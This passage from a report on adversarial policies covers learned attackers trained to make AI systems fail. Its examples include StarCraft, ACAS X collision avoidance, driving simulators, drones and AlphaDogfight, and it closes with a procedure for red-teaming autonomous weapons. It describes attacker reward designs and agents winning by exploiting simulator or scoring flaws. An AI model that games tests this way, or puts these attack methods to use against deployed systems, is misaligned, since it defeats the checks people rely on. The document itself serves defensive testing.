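| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star took an early lead against all three players, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried new strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that it was robust, because none of them found a way to keep beating it and its overall win rate never ended below 50%.

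The trend is less reassuring than the totals. ROA-Star led Jieshi and MacSed early on but finished level with both, so it must have lost more than half of its remaining games against them. A longer series might have shown whether its win rate would settle or keep falling. The players were among the best in the world, so they may have won partly by playing better StarCraft as they got used to an unfamiliar opponent. The researchers could have tested whether the players had found a real exploit by asking a weaker player to copy whatever worked in the last few games.

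## Learned attackers against simulated aircraft, drones and cars

Outside games, researchers have mostly used learned attackers to find failures in simulated aircraft and cars. The attackers often succeed, but few studies check whether a competent pilot or driver would have escaped. Without that check, readers can't tell whether a crash was the victim's error or was unavoidable.

### Steering aircraft towards a near-collision

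Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the pilot to climb, descend or level off, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a likely collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to succeed a system called TCAS. They looked for near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

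The method treats the uncertain parts of a simulation as moves by an attacker. In this simulation, the attacker controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The pilots always obeyed instructions from ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, but they took five seconds to respond, or three if the system was changing an earlier instruction.

The attacker could not see the internals of ACAS X, which came as a compiled program, or the state of the simulation. At each step it picked a seed for the simulator's random-number generator. The simulator then returned how likely the resulting movements were, whether a near-collision had occurred and how close the aircraft had come. The same seeds always reproduced the same encounter, so a tree search could return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there.

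An attacker rewarded only for failures would find many absurd ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming driver who swerves into your lane at the last moment. Their reward therefore also depends on how likely the events are:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

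Here $x_t$ is what the pilots do at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation at that step, and $p$ comes from a statistical model of radar records from US airspace. The bonus $R_E$ rewards a near-collision. Until the attacker finds one, it is guided by the penalty $-d$, where $d$ is the distance at closest approach, because a narrow miss brings a smaller penalty than a wide one. If the bonus is large enough, the attacker first looks for a near-collision and then for a more likely way to reach one.

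Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is highest for the sequence that is most likely as a whole. If every step of one ten-step encounter is twice as likely as the matching step of another, the first encounter is 1,024 times as likely overall, and its reward is about 6.9 higher.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters started from positions already likely to lead to trouble, so this rate is not an estimate of the risk on a real flight.

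In one of the 18, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but the pilot could not respond in time.

In other encounters, two aircraft were flying level at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed. By then, no instruction could have prevented the near-collision. ACAS X could intervene earlier, but would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the model omits the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive.

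With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, every aircraft received conflicting messages about whether to climb or descend, and ACAS X told all three to hold the same vertical rate, so they closed in on one another without separating in height. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

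Lee and colleagues then ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the attacker for causing a near-collision with one system but not the other. They searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best results from each. Of these, 28 were near-collisions with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39.

ACAS X is safer than TCAS overall. In large sets of simulated encounters, its risk of a near-collision was 17% to 54% lower. But it alerts later to avoid unnecessary warnings, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Like KataGo, it has specific weaknesses that a worse system may not share.

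The 28 near-collisions were probably avoidable, since TCAS avoided them. The comparison is inexact because the same seeds can produce different movements once the two systems give different instructions, so TCAS may sometimes have faced an easier encounter.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. It cautions that such tests give no guarantees, because they do not necessarily cover every scenario.

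### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Perfect play in Go guarantees at least half the points when the players swap sides, so a victim that loses 97% of its games must be making mistakes. A crash in traffic doesn't necessarily show that the victim made a mistake, because road users depend on one another to avoid collisions, and an attacker willing to crash can hit even a perfect driver. Real drivers rarely do this because they would suffer too, but a simulated attacker loses nothing unless its reward penalizes crashes.

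One way to separate the victim's errors from the attacker's recklessness is to compare the victim with other drivers. Let $f(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ be the chance of a crash between attacker $\pi_\alpha$ and victim $\pi_\nu$. The avoidable part is

$$f(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} f(\pi_\alpha, \pi)$$

where $\Pi$ contains all drivers with the victim's sensors, brakes and reaction time. They must also reach their destination at a normal pace and not know the attacker's plan in advance. Otherwise the best driver might be one that never leaves the garage.

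If the attacker swerves across the road a few metres ahead, nearly every driver crashes, so the avoidable part is close to zero. It is close to one when the attacker slows down gently and only the victim runs into it. Nobody can test every possible driver, but testing one competent driver gives a lower bound. If the victim crashes in 60% of runs and the competent driver in 20%, at least 40 percentage points of the victim's crash rate were avoidable. The competent driver plays the same role as the baseline player in the three-player test.

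*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test based on free space. In this study, a language model writes traffic scenarios for CARLA, a driving simulator. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5,$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is a braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 72 kilometres per hour, the required space is about 32 metres.

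By this test, the scenarios produced about 37 avoidable collisions per 100 against CARLA's built-in autopilot. The study's avoidable-collision rate was 40% for the autopilot and 84% for TransFuser TraverseV4, a machine-learning driver. The learned driver may have had more errors to find, but the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

The test probably counts too many collisions as avoidable. Suppose a car cuts in 10 metres ahead and brakes hard. The test counts the collision as avoidable if the driver had 40 metres of clear road one second earlier, even though the driver had no reason to brake then. At 72 kilometres per hour, the extra 1.5 metres also allow less than a tenth of a second of reaction time.

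The distinction also matters for training, since a driver can learn little from a crash it could not have prevented. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares several ways of choosing practice scenes. Drivers trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7% of test runs, those trained on unfiltered attacks in 16.0%, and those trained only on solvable attacks in 14.8%. The difference between the last two figures is small enough that it could be chance, but training on solvable attacks took 27% fewer steps to reach the study's targets. The full method also favours scenes the driver can still learn from, and it reduced the crash rate to 11.8%.

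An attacker can also make a car fail without hitting it. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the attacker tries to reduce the victim's total reward, which includes progress and comfort as well as safety. It finds rare but plausible movements that make the victim stall at intersections or leave its intended path, much like the humanoid runner that fell without being touched. However, stopping can be the right response to a car blocking the way, so these failures also need to be compared with what a competent driver would do.

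### Bystanders that cause failures

Other road users can cause failures without meaning to. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes a collision between Google's self-driving car and a bus during a lane change to a wrong assumption about how other vehicles would behave. The researchers used PPO to train nearby cars to provoke failures, and report that a cooperative driving policy did worse against them.

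*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks through neutral agents, which share the victim's surroundings but have no formal part in its task. The researchers tested these attacks in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator, and in small StarCraft II battles where the victim's army fought the game's built-in AI.

The attackers could not see the victim's network, its rewards or the whole scene. They observed their own surroundings and learned at the end of each run how the victim had done. In the driving tasks, they could earn a reward for the victim's failures, such as colliding, arriving late or driving against the traffic.

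A result that arrives only at the end gives little guidance about which earlier actions helped. The researchers therefore trained a second network to read each attacker's observations in sequence and assign a reward to every step. Training adjusts these estimates so that their sum matches the final result:

$$L = \left(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t} \hat{r}_t\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the estimated reward at step $t$. The attacker can then learn from every step, even though it never sees the victim's own reward.

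| Task | Victim's success without attack | Victim's success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |
| StarCraft II, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, ten mixed units on each side | 96% | 0% |

Both driving tasks had three attacking cars and two other vehicles. The paper does not describe how the attacking cars drove or test a competent driver in the victim's place, so the success rates cannot show how many failures came from the victim's errors. For example, three cars could form a moving roadblock, and any driver stuck behind it would arrive late. Highway-env also simplifies car physics and leaves out realistic cameras and other sensors, so it is unclear whether the same manoeuvres would work on a real road.

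The StarCraft results suggest that the attack works partly because the victims never faced a bystander trying to make them lose during training, when the neutral units moved at random. OpenAI's one-against-one bot had a similar gap in its training when it met an early magic wand. But the neutral units may also have physically blocked the victims' armies, which would hinder a competent army too.

Retraining involved the same trade-off as it did for the humanoid runner. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victim's success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The PATROL defence kept a single soldier's success rate at 82% under the original attack, but the rate fell to 38% when the researchers changed the density of attackers and retrained them.

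The researchers also tested CAMP, a defence against tampering with a victim's observations, and concluded that it has no effect on attacks of this kind. It did fail in StarCraft, where the victim won only 6% of battles. At the intersection, however, the victim succeeded in 44% of runs with CAMP, compared with 28% in the original attack, so the defence may have helped there, although the result is still poor.

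### Learned opponents on real drones

Tests on real drones provide some evidence that learned opponents can work outside a simulator. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) describes 42 flights with two 10-centimetre drones, one chasing the other. The learned policies were trained in simulation and ran on the real drones without further training. They flew against other learned policies, simpler controllers and human pilots.

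Each new policy trained against a frozen mixture of earlier opponents. This is much like victim-play, but the aim was to produce a better pilot that could handle many opponents.

*AgilePE* (2026) reports a similar transfer to real drones, with each policy running on board its own aircraft. The pursuer tries to keep the evader in view, and the evader tries to get out of sight. Both experiments show that learned pursuit and evasion can be physically realistic, but neither was designed to find a poor pilot that could beat a good one by exploiting a particular error.

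### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, both report that the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

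The rules reduced air combat to a close-range duel with guns. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away inside a 2-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}.$$

Damage therefore built up ten times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,750 feet. An aircraft lost when it ran out of health or dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

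The agents received the exact position, speed, orientation and health of their opponent, and could act 50 times per simulated second. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual-reality display meant to give the human pilot matching information. It showed the opponent's distance and relative altitude, the two aircraft's closing speed, and both sides' health.

The contest was unequal even with matched information, because the pilot had to read a display and fly with a joystick while the agent received the numbers directly. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which entered a team, notes that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. It also says Heron's agent won by taking shots while facing its opponents, a difficult manoeuvre that pilots seldom use.

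DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, suggested another explanation. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes him as saying that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulation. If so, its advantage might disappear in a real aircraft. The artifact would be a flaw in the test, like the rule that let the Sumo Ants attacker avoid defeat by jumping to the ground.

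The match was also a weak test of the agent's resistance to exploits. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the pilot had watched the earlier fights and tried evasive manoeuvres, which helped him survive longer, but he never fired a shot. *AI Versus Ace* reports that the rules did not let agents learn during the contest, so the agent could not adapt to him, but he had only five attempts and at most 25 minutes of fighting in total to find a weakness.

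Five wins are also weak evidence about the agent's true win rate. Even a pilot with a 45% chance in each fight would lose all five in about one of every 20 such matches. Other pilots might have known better tactics, and finding a working exploit can take far more than five attempts. OpenAI Five won more than 450 public games before its first loss in the Arena. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy an attack on KataGo that he already knew about.

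Heron's agent lost some fights even within the contest, with 213 kills and 16 deaths against other AI agents by the Center for Public Integrity's count. A tester looking for exploits could have started with those 16 losses, then trained an attacker against the frozen agent over many thousands of fights. The three-player test, with an ordinary pilot as the baseline, could then have helped to distinguish an exploit from better flying.

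Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. This makes it less likely that Heron's result was a fluke or that the pilot it beat was unusually weak. But both agents had perfect information in the same simulator, so the second result doesn't rule out that the simulation gave them an advantage.

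DARPA had a different goal from the start, which Javorsek said was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres. The wider programme later moved to real aircraft, and Johns Hopkins APL describes a May 2024 flight in which the US Air Force Secretary rode in an F-16 piloted by AI.

Nobody appears to have published a study of an attacker trained against a military agent in service. The nearest published case is civilian. Lee and colleagues searched for failures in TCAS using a version of the software that airliners already carried, but ran it only in a simulator. Armed forces may have done similar tests on their own systems without publishing the results.

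## What a learned red force can and cannot show about an autonomous weapon

In a military test, a red force plays the enemy. Traditionally it is a group of people using a real opponent's known tactics. A learned red force is an attacker trained against the weapon's own software, and it may win by doing something no soldier would think of. Testers then have to decide whether the win reveals a weakness that matters in war or only a quirk of the test.

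### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main US requirement. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

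The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive mentioned adaptive adversaries but not countermeasures, and it said that testing would "ensure" the result. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the new wording "a softer requirement". It is also more accurate about testing, since no number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will do against an enemy who adapts. But the new directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability later.

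The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September, and notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. No updated version appears to be public.

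The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed rules for operational testing, which checks a system under realistic conditions of use. Testers must keep a set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include "evasion", which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. An adversarial policy fits that definition well.

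The manual states that it does not apply to reinforcement learning and will be updated when test procedures for that method mature. A weapon trained the same way as KataGo or OpenAI Five would therefore fall outside the manual, although Directive 3000.09 would still cover it.

Withheld data also can't replace an opponent that adapts its actions after studying the system, because testers fix the data in advance. KataGo would have done very well on almost any set of positions from ordinary games, because the ring trap rarely appears in them.

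Other guidance is more relevant to this problem. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) on earlier, developmental testing of autonomous systems lists adversarial testing among its methods. The White House memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security, but these methods may remain secret because the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

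Written requirements don't guarantee compliance either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects that use AI don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines.

### Does a bizarre behaviour count as practicable?

The directive's glossary does not define "practicable". In ordinary English, an action is practicable if someone can carry it out, however odd it looks. A stricter reader might stress "realistic" and include only actions a sensible enemy would be likely to try, which would rule out many adversarial policies.

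Other parts of the Department of Defense directive give some support to each reading. Its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, other enemy actions and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which favours the broad reading. But a modified weapon needs new senior approval if the "expected adversarial countermeasures" have changed substantially, which ties approval to what officials foresee. Still, officials can hardly call an exploit unforeseen once a red force has found it.

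The broad reading is therefore more convincing. Testers should not dismiss a behaviour just because it looks silly, but they need evidence that an enemy could carry it out.

In a hypothetical case, an autonomous interceptor guards an airfield against small drones under an operator's supervision. A learned red force discovers that one drone flying slow circles at the edge of the defended area will keep the interceptor turning back and forth while a second drone reaches the runway. A human crew would soon learn to ignore the circling drone, much as a competent StarCraft player would have left a few units at home against MaNa's transport.

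### The case for taking strange wins seriously

An enemy attacking the airfield only has to get its drones to the runway, whether or not they could beat a good human crew. Every interceptor with the same frozen policy would have the same weakness, so a trick that works once could work at every base until someone changes the software.

People can learn these tricks too, as Pelrine did with the ring attack and one team did in OpenAI's Arena. An enemy might not need a trained attacker if its pilots see the interceptor often enough.

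One reply is that these people had unusually good conditions for learning. Pelrine was already a strong amateur, and he could study complete records and lose as often as he liked. A pilot who tries an unproven trick in combat may lose the aircraft and learn nothing about why the trick failed. This is a good reason to expect some exploits will never spread, especially those that need precise timing. But it is less reassuring when the enemy can send cheap drones and record what the interceptor does each time.

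The enemy's own losses matter as well. A Go attacker can give up stones freely as long as it wins the game, and a simulated attacker can disregard lost drones in the same way. If the circling trick worked only after the enemy had lost 40 drones, its commander might prefer to use them in a simple mass attack. Testers should therefore record the attacker's losses in each win as well as its win rate.

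### When the win depends on the test

A learned attacker searches for anything that leads to reward, including mistakes in the simulator. For example, the interceptor's simulated radar might lose track of any drone flying at exactly ground level, where a real drone would crash. DARPA's programme manager suspected that a similar fault was behind Heron's success in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

Repeating the attack in another simulator or on real equipment can show whether it works only in the original simulator. Even if it does, it is useful to testers because it can expose errors that affect other results. If the simulated radar is wrong near the ground, earlier low-altitude results may be wrong too, including those in which the interceptor won.

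If a win disappears in the second simulator, the interceptor may still have the flaw, because the attacker may have tuned its timing to the first simulator. The attacker trained against KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, although Leela Zero had the same flaw. Testers should let the attacker train further in the second simulator before dismissing the exploit.

Scoring raises a similar problem, as it did in the pass attack on KataGo. For a weapon, testers should check whether the rule behind the red force's win has a counterpart in the mission. If the interceptor "loses" because the scoring program counts a wrecked drone on the runway as a successful attack, they should correct the program.

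Some rules that a red force can exploit also apply outside the test. The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. A red force that stalls until time runs out would be exploiting a real feature of the weapon, whereas the move limit that one KataGo attacker exploited was only part of the training setup. Developers can't fix this weakness by deleting the rule, because it protects people outside the intended area. They would have to plan for what happens when time runs out, for example by having another defence take over.

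### When the attacker knows too much

KataGo's attackers could query its network freely, but an enemy would rarely have a copy of a secret weapon's policy. A critic could reasonably object that an exploit found with such access is weak evidence of what an enemy could do after seeing the weapon only briefly in battle.

Yet less access can be enough, as the black-box attacks on simulated humanoids showed. An enemy could also steal the software or capture a weapon intact, then test attacks on it for months. Access matters most while someone is looking for an exploit. Once it is found, a person may be able to use it without any access, as Pelrine's games showed.

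Keeping an autonomous weapon's software secret makes an exploit harder to find but does not fix the underlying flaw. A sensible tester would report two results, one for an attacker with full access and one for an attacker limited to what an enemy could plausibly observe. The difference between them estimates how much the weapon's safety depends on that secrecy.

### When the red force never fights properly

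An attacker that wins by exploiting one error may leave most of a weapon's abilities untested. An interceptor tested only against circling drones would never face a coordinated attack from several directions, jamming, or a pilot who knows how to use terrain. Fixing its response to circling drones might produce a weapon that resists strange behaviour but loses to a competent enemy.

This objection is correct, and testers can answer it by using two red forces. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, wants test ranges to reproduce the capabilities and tactics of current and future enemies. A doctrinal red force can do this because it fights as a real enemy is expected to. A learned attacker can look for errors that such opponents would rarely expose. The doctrinal force can also test the weapon after repairs, because retraining against one attacker can reduce skill against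 ordinary opponents, as it did for the humanoid runner.

### What 1,000 trials without a loss prove

Suppose the interceptor faces ordinary opponents in 1,000 independent trials and never loses. If its true loss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest loss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

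The loss rate is therefore below about 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one loss in more than 95% of such tests. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 10,000 trials with no losses would lower it to about 0.03%.

The calculation assumes that testers draw the opponents at random from some set, and the limit applies only to that set. If no opponent in the set uses the circling trick, testers will learn nothing about the trick from 1,000 trials or from a million.

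Trials flown by the same crew are also not fully independent. If ten crews fly 100 trials each, the test has sampled only ten ways of fighting. If all ten fail, the same formula puts an upper limit of about 26% on the share of similar crews who could reliably beat the interceptor. Lowering that limit takes new crews, because more trials with the same ones hardly change it.

In war, the enemy decides how common the trick is. Let $\lambda$ be the share of attacks that use it, $w$ the interceptor's loss rate against those attacks, and $p$ its loss rate against the rest. The overall loss rate is

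$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda w.$$

The table uses the 0.3% limit for $p$ and assumes that the trick succeeds 90% of the time.

| Share of attacks using the trick | Interceptor's overall loss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% |

The weapon is the same in every row. An enemy that discovers the trick can move from the first row to the last as fast as it can train its pilots, and no one could predict this shift from the original 1,000 trials.

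### What a failed attack proves

If a learned attacker also fails, that is some evidence of safety, but only against similar attacks. An attacker's training may succeed from one random start and fail from another. If $k$ independent training runs all fail, the formula above gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$ on the chance that another run of the same kind would succeed, again with 95% confidence.

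| Failed training runs | Upper limit on the next run's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failed run proves almost nothing. Even 59 failures are evidence only about runs with the same method, access, amount of computation and starting point. A different starting point led to the gift attack on KataGo, and longer training made the ring attack work against deep search.

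How much a failure should reassure testers depends on how likely the attack was to find a flaw if there was one. Let $q$ be the chance of an exploitable flaw before the search, and $d$ the chance that the search would find it. After a failed search, the chance that there is a flaw becomes

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a weapon has a flaw. If their search would find an existing flaw 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 41%. If the search would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a new weapon, but testers can get a rough idea by running the same search on an older version with a known flaw. If the search can't find that flaw, it should not reassure anyone about the new version, and even a search that does find it may still miss a subtler one.

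A learned red force's results are hard to interpret without knowing how much access to the weapon and how much computation it had. A win with little of either is the most worrying, because an enemy could do the same, while a failure is most reassuring when the red force had plenty of both.

### A test procedure

The evidence from games and simulations suggests the following procedure for a weapon with a learned policy:

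1. Record what the attacker can observe and query, how much computation it may use, and where its training starts. Testers should set these conditions before they see any results. Under the manual from the Department of Defense, they should seek contract terms that give them the developer's models, including trained parameters, so attacks with full access should be possible.
2. Run the attack on an older or deliberately weakened version with a known flaw, to check that the search works.
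3. Train several attackers independently, with different starting points and rewards. At least one should prefer likely behaviour, as in the stress tests of aircraft collision avoidance. Testers should pick the best attacker using one set of trials and measure its win rate in a new set, because the best score among many is partly luck.
4. Put a competent crew or a different defence system in the weapon's place and repeat the attack. If they lose too, the attacker may simply have found a sound tactic. The manual recommends a similar idea, differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreements as signs of a fault.
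5. Repeat each win in a separately built simulator, with further training for the attacker if necessary, and then on hardware where this is safe.
6. Ask people to attempt the exploit with equipment an enemy could have. They should get a description and some practice, but no help from the trained attacker during the trial.
7. After each repair, train new attackers against the repaired weapon. Beating the old attacker isn't enough, as the repeated failures to secure KataGo showed.
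8. Test every version against a separate doctrinal red force, so that a repair can't quietly weaken ordinary performance.

The sixth step should include the operator who would normally supervise the weapon. A person might spot the circling drone and override the interceptor, which would make the complete system safer than its policy alone. But testers shouldn't assume the operator will get a warning. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed high until it was too late to save the ring, and an operator watching a similar estimate on a display would have little reason to step in.

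The results can guide what happens next:

| Result of the checks | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails in the second simulator, even after more training | An error in the first simulator | Correct it and repeat any earlier tests it may have affected |
| The win depends on a rule that exists only in the test | A scoring error | Change the rule |
| A competent crew loses as well | A sound tactic or a limit of the equipment | Improve the equipment or limit where the weapon is used |
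| The trained attacker wins on hardware, but people can't copy it | A real flaw that is hard to exploit | Repair it, and assume that a well-equipped enemy could find it |
| People can reproduce the win with ordinary equipment | A practicable countermeasure | Repair the flaw or restrict the weapon before fielding |

In the imaginary case, two of five attackers find the circling trick, one exploits the radar error near the ground, and two find nothing. The radar trick never works in the second simulator. Circling wins 90% of trials in the first simulator and 70% in the second. After an afternoon of practice, human pilots succeed with it in 12 of 20 live attempts. With so few attempts, their true success rate could be from about 36% to 81%, but even 36% is far above the 0.3% limit from the ordinary trials. Circling is therefore a practical countermeasure, and the fault is mainly in the policy,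 since a human crew in the interceptor's place loses only 2 of 20 attempts.

The developers respond by training the interceptor to ignore drones that circle. A newly trained attacker soon learns to fly two circles and then head straight for the runway, while the interceptor ignores it. Testers who only replayed the original attack would miss this new fault. KataGo's patch against early passing also created a new weakness.

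The Department of Defense directive covers part of this cycle. Before fielding a weapon, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also requires further testing after changes, to check that critical safety features have not got worse. Neither requirement specifically calls for testing against a new attacker. Fast reprogramming is valuable, but finding out whether a patch works may take weeks, even if the developer can produce it overnight.

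### What it would cost

A research group had enough computing power to train an adversarial policy against a Go AI. Training one against an autonomous weapon may take far more computation, because a realistic simulation of radar, weather and flight can run much more slowly than a board game.

The ring attacker played about a million games. If each trial of the interceptor took five minutes and the simulator ran in real time, a million trials would take nine and a half years on one machine, or three and a half days with 1,000 copies in parallel. Test rigs that include the weapon's real electronics are harder to copy, and ten of them would take almost a year to run the same million trials. Testers would therefore have to do most of the search in fast simulators and save the rigs for checking what it finds.

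A shortage of staff may limit testing more than a shortage of computers. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, describes the effects of cuts that the Secretary of Defense ordered at DOT&E in May 2025. The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered only to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO warns that if the staff shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively.

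DOT&E oversees tests that other organisations carry out, so these cuts don't directly show how many people could run a learned red force. But someone independent has to judge whether an attacker had a fair chance and whether a strange win was real, because a developer under pressure to deliver has an interest in calling any such win a simulator error.

If money is short, the full procedure makes most sense for weapons that could kill the wrong people or that many units will share. For other weapons, a few attackers in a fast simulator would be much better than none. The cheapest useful step may be to invite skilled people to try to break the system, as OpenAI did with its one-against-one bot.

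### Who should know about an exploit

A successful test gives testers a working method for defeating their own side's weapon. The trained attacker is as sensitive as a written description of that method, because anyone who obtains it can run it or study its trials. Both need at least as much protection as the weapon's software.

Secrecy makes an autonomous weapon's faults harder to repair. KataGo's developer could repair faults because outside researchers reported them, and OpenAI could learn from thousands of public games. Developers of a secret weapon get neither kind of help. Armed forces can partly make up for this by giving several separate teams access to the weapon and not telling them what the others have found.

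Developers need the details of an exploit to fix the fault, but once testers share those details, they cannot reuse the exploit as a test. The Department of Defense manual forbids testers from sharing their independent test data with developers for much the same reason. Testers could share some examples of an exploit and withhold others, then test the repaired weapon against the withheld examples and against new attackers. If the developers have only taught the weapon to recognise the examples they were given, testers have a good chance of discovering this from the withheld ones.

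Operators also have a strong claim to know. The Department of Defense directive requires training that helps operators and commanders understand a weapon's limits, including those that result from enemy action. A crew that has heard about the circling trick can watch for it while the developers work on a repair. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, but a crew that doesn't know may trust the weapon while an enemy is exploiting its weakness. A warning can often leave out how the exploit works. For the interceptor, it could be enough to tell crews to take manual control when a drone lingers at the edge of the defended area.

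NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Congress could use these reports to judge whether a programme had searched seriously for exploits and fixed those it found. The reports would only need to include the number of attackers, their access and computation, and their win rates before and after repair, not the exploits themselves.

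Officials may also be tempted to leave a flaw unrepaired so that they can exploit it in a rival's weapon. Several independently built Go programs shared the ring error, so a trick that defeats one country's interceptor might also defeat another's, and officials might worry that an obvious repair could reveal the trick. Leaving the flaw in place would be dangerous, because the rival can also train an attacker to look for it.
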